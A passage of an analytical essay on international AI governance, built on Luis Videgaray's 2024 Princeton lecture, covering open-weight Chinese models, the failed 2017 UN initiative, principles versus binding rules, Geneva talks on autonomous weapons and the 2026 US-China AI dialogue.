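How much takers rely on American suppliers also depends on whether closed models keep their advantage over open ones. At Princeton, Videgaray tentatively gave closed models the advantage but acknowledged that open models were making significant progress. He said the outcome would largely determine how AI spreads and what role developing countries play in it.

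Videgaray has been right about quality so far, because China's open-weight models still trail the best closed American ones. But users do not always choose the strongest model. In November 2026 The Record reported the findings of two Republican committee chairs (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). They found that American start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because the models were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise.

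These companies could have bought the best American models, so a low price evidently mattered more to them than a lead of a few months. Price should matter at least as much in poorer countries, but there is less evidence about them. Chatham House observed that most countries depend on some part of American AI technology while others prefer China's open models, but it gave no figures.

The committee chairs called the trend a security risk and wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If Washington adopted that policy, foreign companies that sell to the American government might have to remove Chinese models from their products. Companies that chose a cheap Chinese model could then lose American customers.

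Open-weight models reduce a taker's exposure to a cut-off, because once a country has downloaded a model, neither Washington nor Beijing can easily stop it from running that version. The country needs computers to run it, which makes some local computing power more useful than Videgaray suggested. It still depends on the Chinese developer for new versions. Open-weight models do not overturn Videgaray's economic argument, because training them is still expensive and few countries can do it.

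Free models also make Videgaray's advice on guarantees harder to follow. A Costa Rican developer that pays for access to a closed model has a contract with the supplier, and the government can try to influence its terms. A developer that downloads a free model usually accepts a licence that disclaims liability. If the product harms someone, the local developer may be the only company that the regulator can hold responsible.

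## Can governments agree on rules for AI while the two powers compete?

Videgaray told his Princeton audience in April 2024 that most of the world would benefit from global regulation of AI, but it was "very difficult to get it done". He had tried and failed to start an international discussion in 2017. Since the lecture, governments have agreed to draft rules on autonomous weapons without deciding whether the rules will be binding, and the United States and China have set up a dialogue on AI risks.

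### The 2017 initiative at the United Nations

As foreign minister, Videgaray wanted the United Nations to promote best practices in AI and share knowledge about it, particularly with emerging and less developed economies. He said in the Princeton lecture that he presented the idea to an almost empty room, and that the initiative failed because many people at the UN did not take AI seriously and associated it with the *Terminator* films.

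An earlier account, published by MIT News in 2019, is more favourable. It credited Videgaray with directing Mexico's "leading role" in bringing an inclusive debate on AI to the UN, and did not mention a rejection. He said then that AI had gone from "science-fiction" in his first year as foreign minister to a major political issue in his second. Both versions could be true if the proposal failed in 2017 and the subject gained support in 2018. But both come from Videgaray, and neither identifies the text Mexico put forward, the UN body that turned it down, or what Mexico did at the UN once governments had begun to take AI seriously.

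According to Videgaray, the obstacle in 2017 was indifference, and the rivalry between the United States and China played no part. By 2024 governments were convinced that AI mattered, and he gave other reasons for the lack of agreement.

### Principles and binding rules

Governments began with national strategies. Canada published the first in 2017, and Videgaray counted at least 50 by 2024. He thought they had done little for regulation but had influenced public spending and the use of AI in government. Statements of principles followed, and he counted more than 100. He considered the 2019 principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, the most influential. They include privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability.

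Videgaray suggested reading the word "principles" as "desires". A government can endorse every item on a list of principles because it doesn't have to decide which should give way when two conflict, as it would when writing a binding rule.

As one example of how principles can conflict, Videgaray said that differential privacy can make bias worse. This technique protects individuals by adding random noise to data or to the results drawn from it. The noise probably worsens bias because it distorts the figures for small groups more than those for large ones, so a system may become less accurate for minorities. Governments can endorse both privacy and fairness in a statement of principles, but lawmakers have to decide how much accuracy to give up for how much privacy, and a treaty would require many governments to accept the same answer.

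Binding rules also attract lobbyists. Videgaray thought interest groups had paid little attention to strategies and principles but were very active over the European Union's AI Act. (The transcript attributes this answer to Brunnermeier, but it responds to Brunnermeier's own question and refers to a later part of Videgaray's talk.) The first draft of the act appeared in April 2021. Lawmakers had to amend it when generative AI emerged, and in April 2024 Videgaray did not expect it to take effect for another two years. A treaty between the United States and China would lack the shared parliament and court that the EU's members have.

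He had been more neutral in 2022. In MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Critical questions in AI policy*, he listed the choice between binding rules and voluntary guidelines as one of several open questions in designing an AI law, though he was discussing legislation rather than treaties. He added that countries were following different schools of thought and that a "good" law might depend on context. His answer in the other interview from that year, MIT News' *Global challenges surrounding the deployment of AI*, does not cover cooperation between governments.

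According to the 2019 article, his MIT project would explore "different options and elements of potential international agreements" but would not draft any. He is not known to have published a list of those elements. His Barbados slides of November 2024, which emphasize exchanging information across borders, come closest.

### Who wants global rules?

Brunnermeier asked Videgaray whether smaller economies had more to gain from global rules, and whether the countries that make AI had less incentive to want them. "Definitely, yes," Videgaray replied, but he elaborated only on the smaller economies. The countries that make AI likely have less incentive partly because they can already regulate their own companies, and global rules would give other governments a say over those companies. A country that only uses AI has little control over foreign suppliers now, and global rules would give it some.

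Governments do not always follow these incentives. Videgaray pointed out that India, which relies heavily on foreign models, had said in 2023 that it would not regulate AI for the time being because innovation came first. Brazil, in a similar position, had introduced a comprehensive bill inspired by the European one. When Brunnermeier raised the idea that Europe could pass a law easily because it had few AI companies to object, Videgaray called that "too cynical of a view". He attributed the AI Act to a deep conviction about human rights and the role of the state. If conviction can lead Europe to regulate, commercial interest alone may not determine what the makers do either, though Videgaray did not make that argument.

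He also did not say which institution should write global rules. In the poll before the lecture, 40% of the audience chose the G20 or the United Nations and 30% an arrangement like the Geneva Conventions. Another 16% preferred the G7 or the OECD, and 14% a body like the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. Videgaray did not comment on the result.

Later Brunnermeier suggested that it might be good for countries to try different rules, find out which work best and then adopt those. The transcript includes the reply, "I 100% agree with that", in Brunnermeier's turn, but it answers his question, so it almost certainly came from Videgaray. The speaker added that countries can learn a lot from their differences, provided they adapt when something does not work instead of "doubling down".

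This fits his opening statement that nobody really knows how to regulate AI. It also weakens the case for global rules in the near future, because a bad global rule would repeat the same mistake everywhere and leave no country with a different rule to learn from. He did not say how he would reconcile the two views. One way is to separate subjects by who would be harmed. A poor law on bank lending mostly hurts the country's own borrowers, and other countries can learn from the mistake. But if a country permits a dangerous weapon, the victims may be people elsewhere, so national experiments are a poor substitute for a common rule.

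### Autonomous weapons

Videgaray used lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, as an example of how hard agreement is "even within a single domain". He said talks in Geneva had started in 2018 with the goal of having something done by the end of 2019, and that this still had not happened.

The talks began earlier than he said. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its members agreed on a first mandate for discussions in November 2013, and experts held their first informal meeting in May 2014. A formal group of government experts first met in November 2017. No available source confirms the 2019 deadline, but the participants adopted 11 guiding principles that year. The actual dates support his argument better than his own do, because the talks had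 taken longer and had produced principles but no rules.

In November 2026 the convention's 128 member states met in Geneva to decide what to do next. More than 100 states wanted a new law. Seven of them, including Mexico, Brazil and Austria, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian. Before the meeting, Bot Mutiny had reported that Russia and the United States were both trying to block binding rules. Russia objected to a mandate for a binding treaty, and delegates could not overcome its objections in an all-night session that ended on 21 November.

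Countries at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument within two years, and left open whether it will be legally binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, described the result as a minimal consensus, while Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, presented it as a postponement to 2028. Still, governments have moved beyond discussion by agreeing to work on a text.

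Videgaray's account of incentives explains part of this, since most states wanted binding rules and the leading maker of AI did not. But Russia, which did the most to block them, is not among the leading developers of foundation models, and its interest is military. On weapons, the important division is between countries that expect to gain from using them and countries that expect to face them, which differs from the division between makers and takers of AI.

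The convention's consensus rule is also part of the explanation, because it lets a single member block a mandate that nearly all the others support. In the 1990s, governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines ran into the same problem and negotiated a treaty outside the convention. They finished it in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. If supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons also negotiated outside the convention, they would probably get binding rules sooner, but without the countries whose weapons worry them most.

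### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In his Princeton lecture, Videgaray mentioned the decline in contact between American and Chinese academics, but not talks between the two governments. In May 2024, about three weeks after the lecture, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI.

The two governments discussed AI again in September 2026. China's commerce ministry said they had held their "first dialogue" on AI during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They had already met about AI in Geneva, so this was the first dialogue only within the trade talks.

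Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The White House used the term "Super Intelligence", which President Trump prefers to "AI", and promised the next exchange "by November", while China's State Council wrote "in November". In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the summit had brought no major breakthroughs. Some experts still thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

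In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington wanted the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

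These details matter because a government may not want to report its own incident. An alert could reveal a weakness in its best model, or the existence of a model its rival did not know about. The channel will be most useful when an incident threatens both countries, or when silence might lead the other side to mistake an accident for an attack.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A limited search found no report of a separate dialogue session that month, so the summit may have taken its place.

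The next day Bessent announced a more specific result, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "major military actions", a much narrower category. A week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

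Under Videgaray's distinction, this is a principle. Both presidents can accept it because they have not had to decide what counts as involvement. An officer who takes a few seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by AI is involved in some sense. A binding rule would have to specify whether that is enough, and a strict answer would slow down the armed forces that obeyed it. Each government would then want proof that the other was obeying too, which is hard to get when the evidence is in military software.

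Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and the competition continued. That same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. So far the two governments have agreed on exchanges that require little of them, and neither is known to have accepted a limit on the models it builds.

Trump's position is what one would expect from Videgaray's answer about the makers. Xi's fits less well, since China is a maker too. A country that is behind may have more to gain from coordination, especially if it gets access to the leading country's testing methods. China may also be worried about the technology itself. It could have both motives, and public statements do not show which matters more.

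Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. The dialogue and the incident channel are bilateral, and neither government's announcement provides for warning other countries. If a fault in an American model harmed users in Costa Rica, the United States could use the channel to tell China but would have no similar commitment to tell Costa Rica. In 2019 Videgaray complained that AI would affect every country while many were "not part of the discussion".
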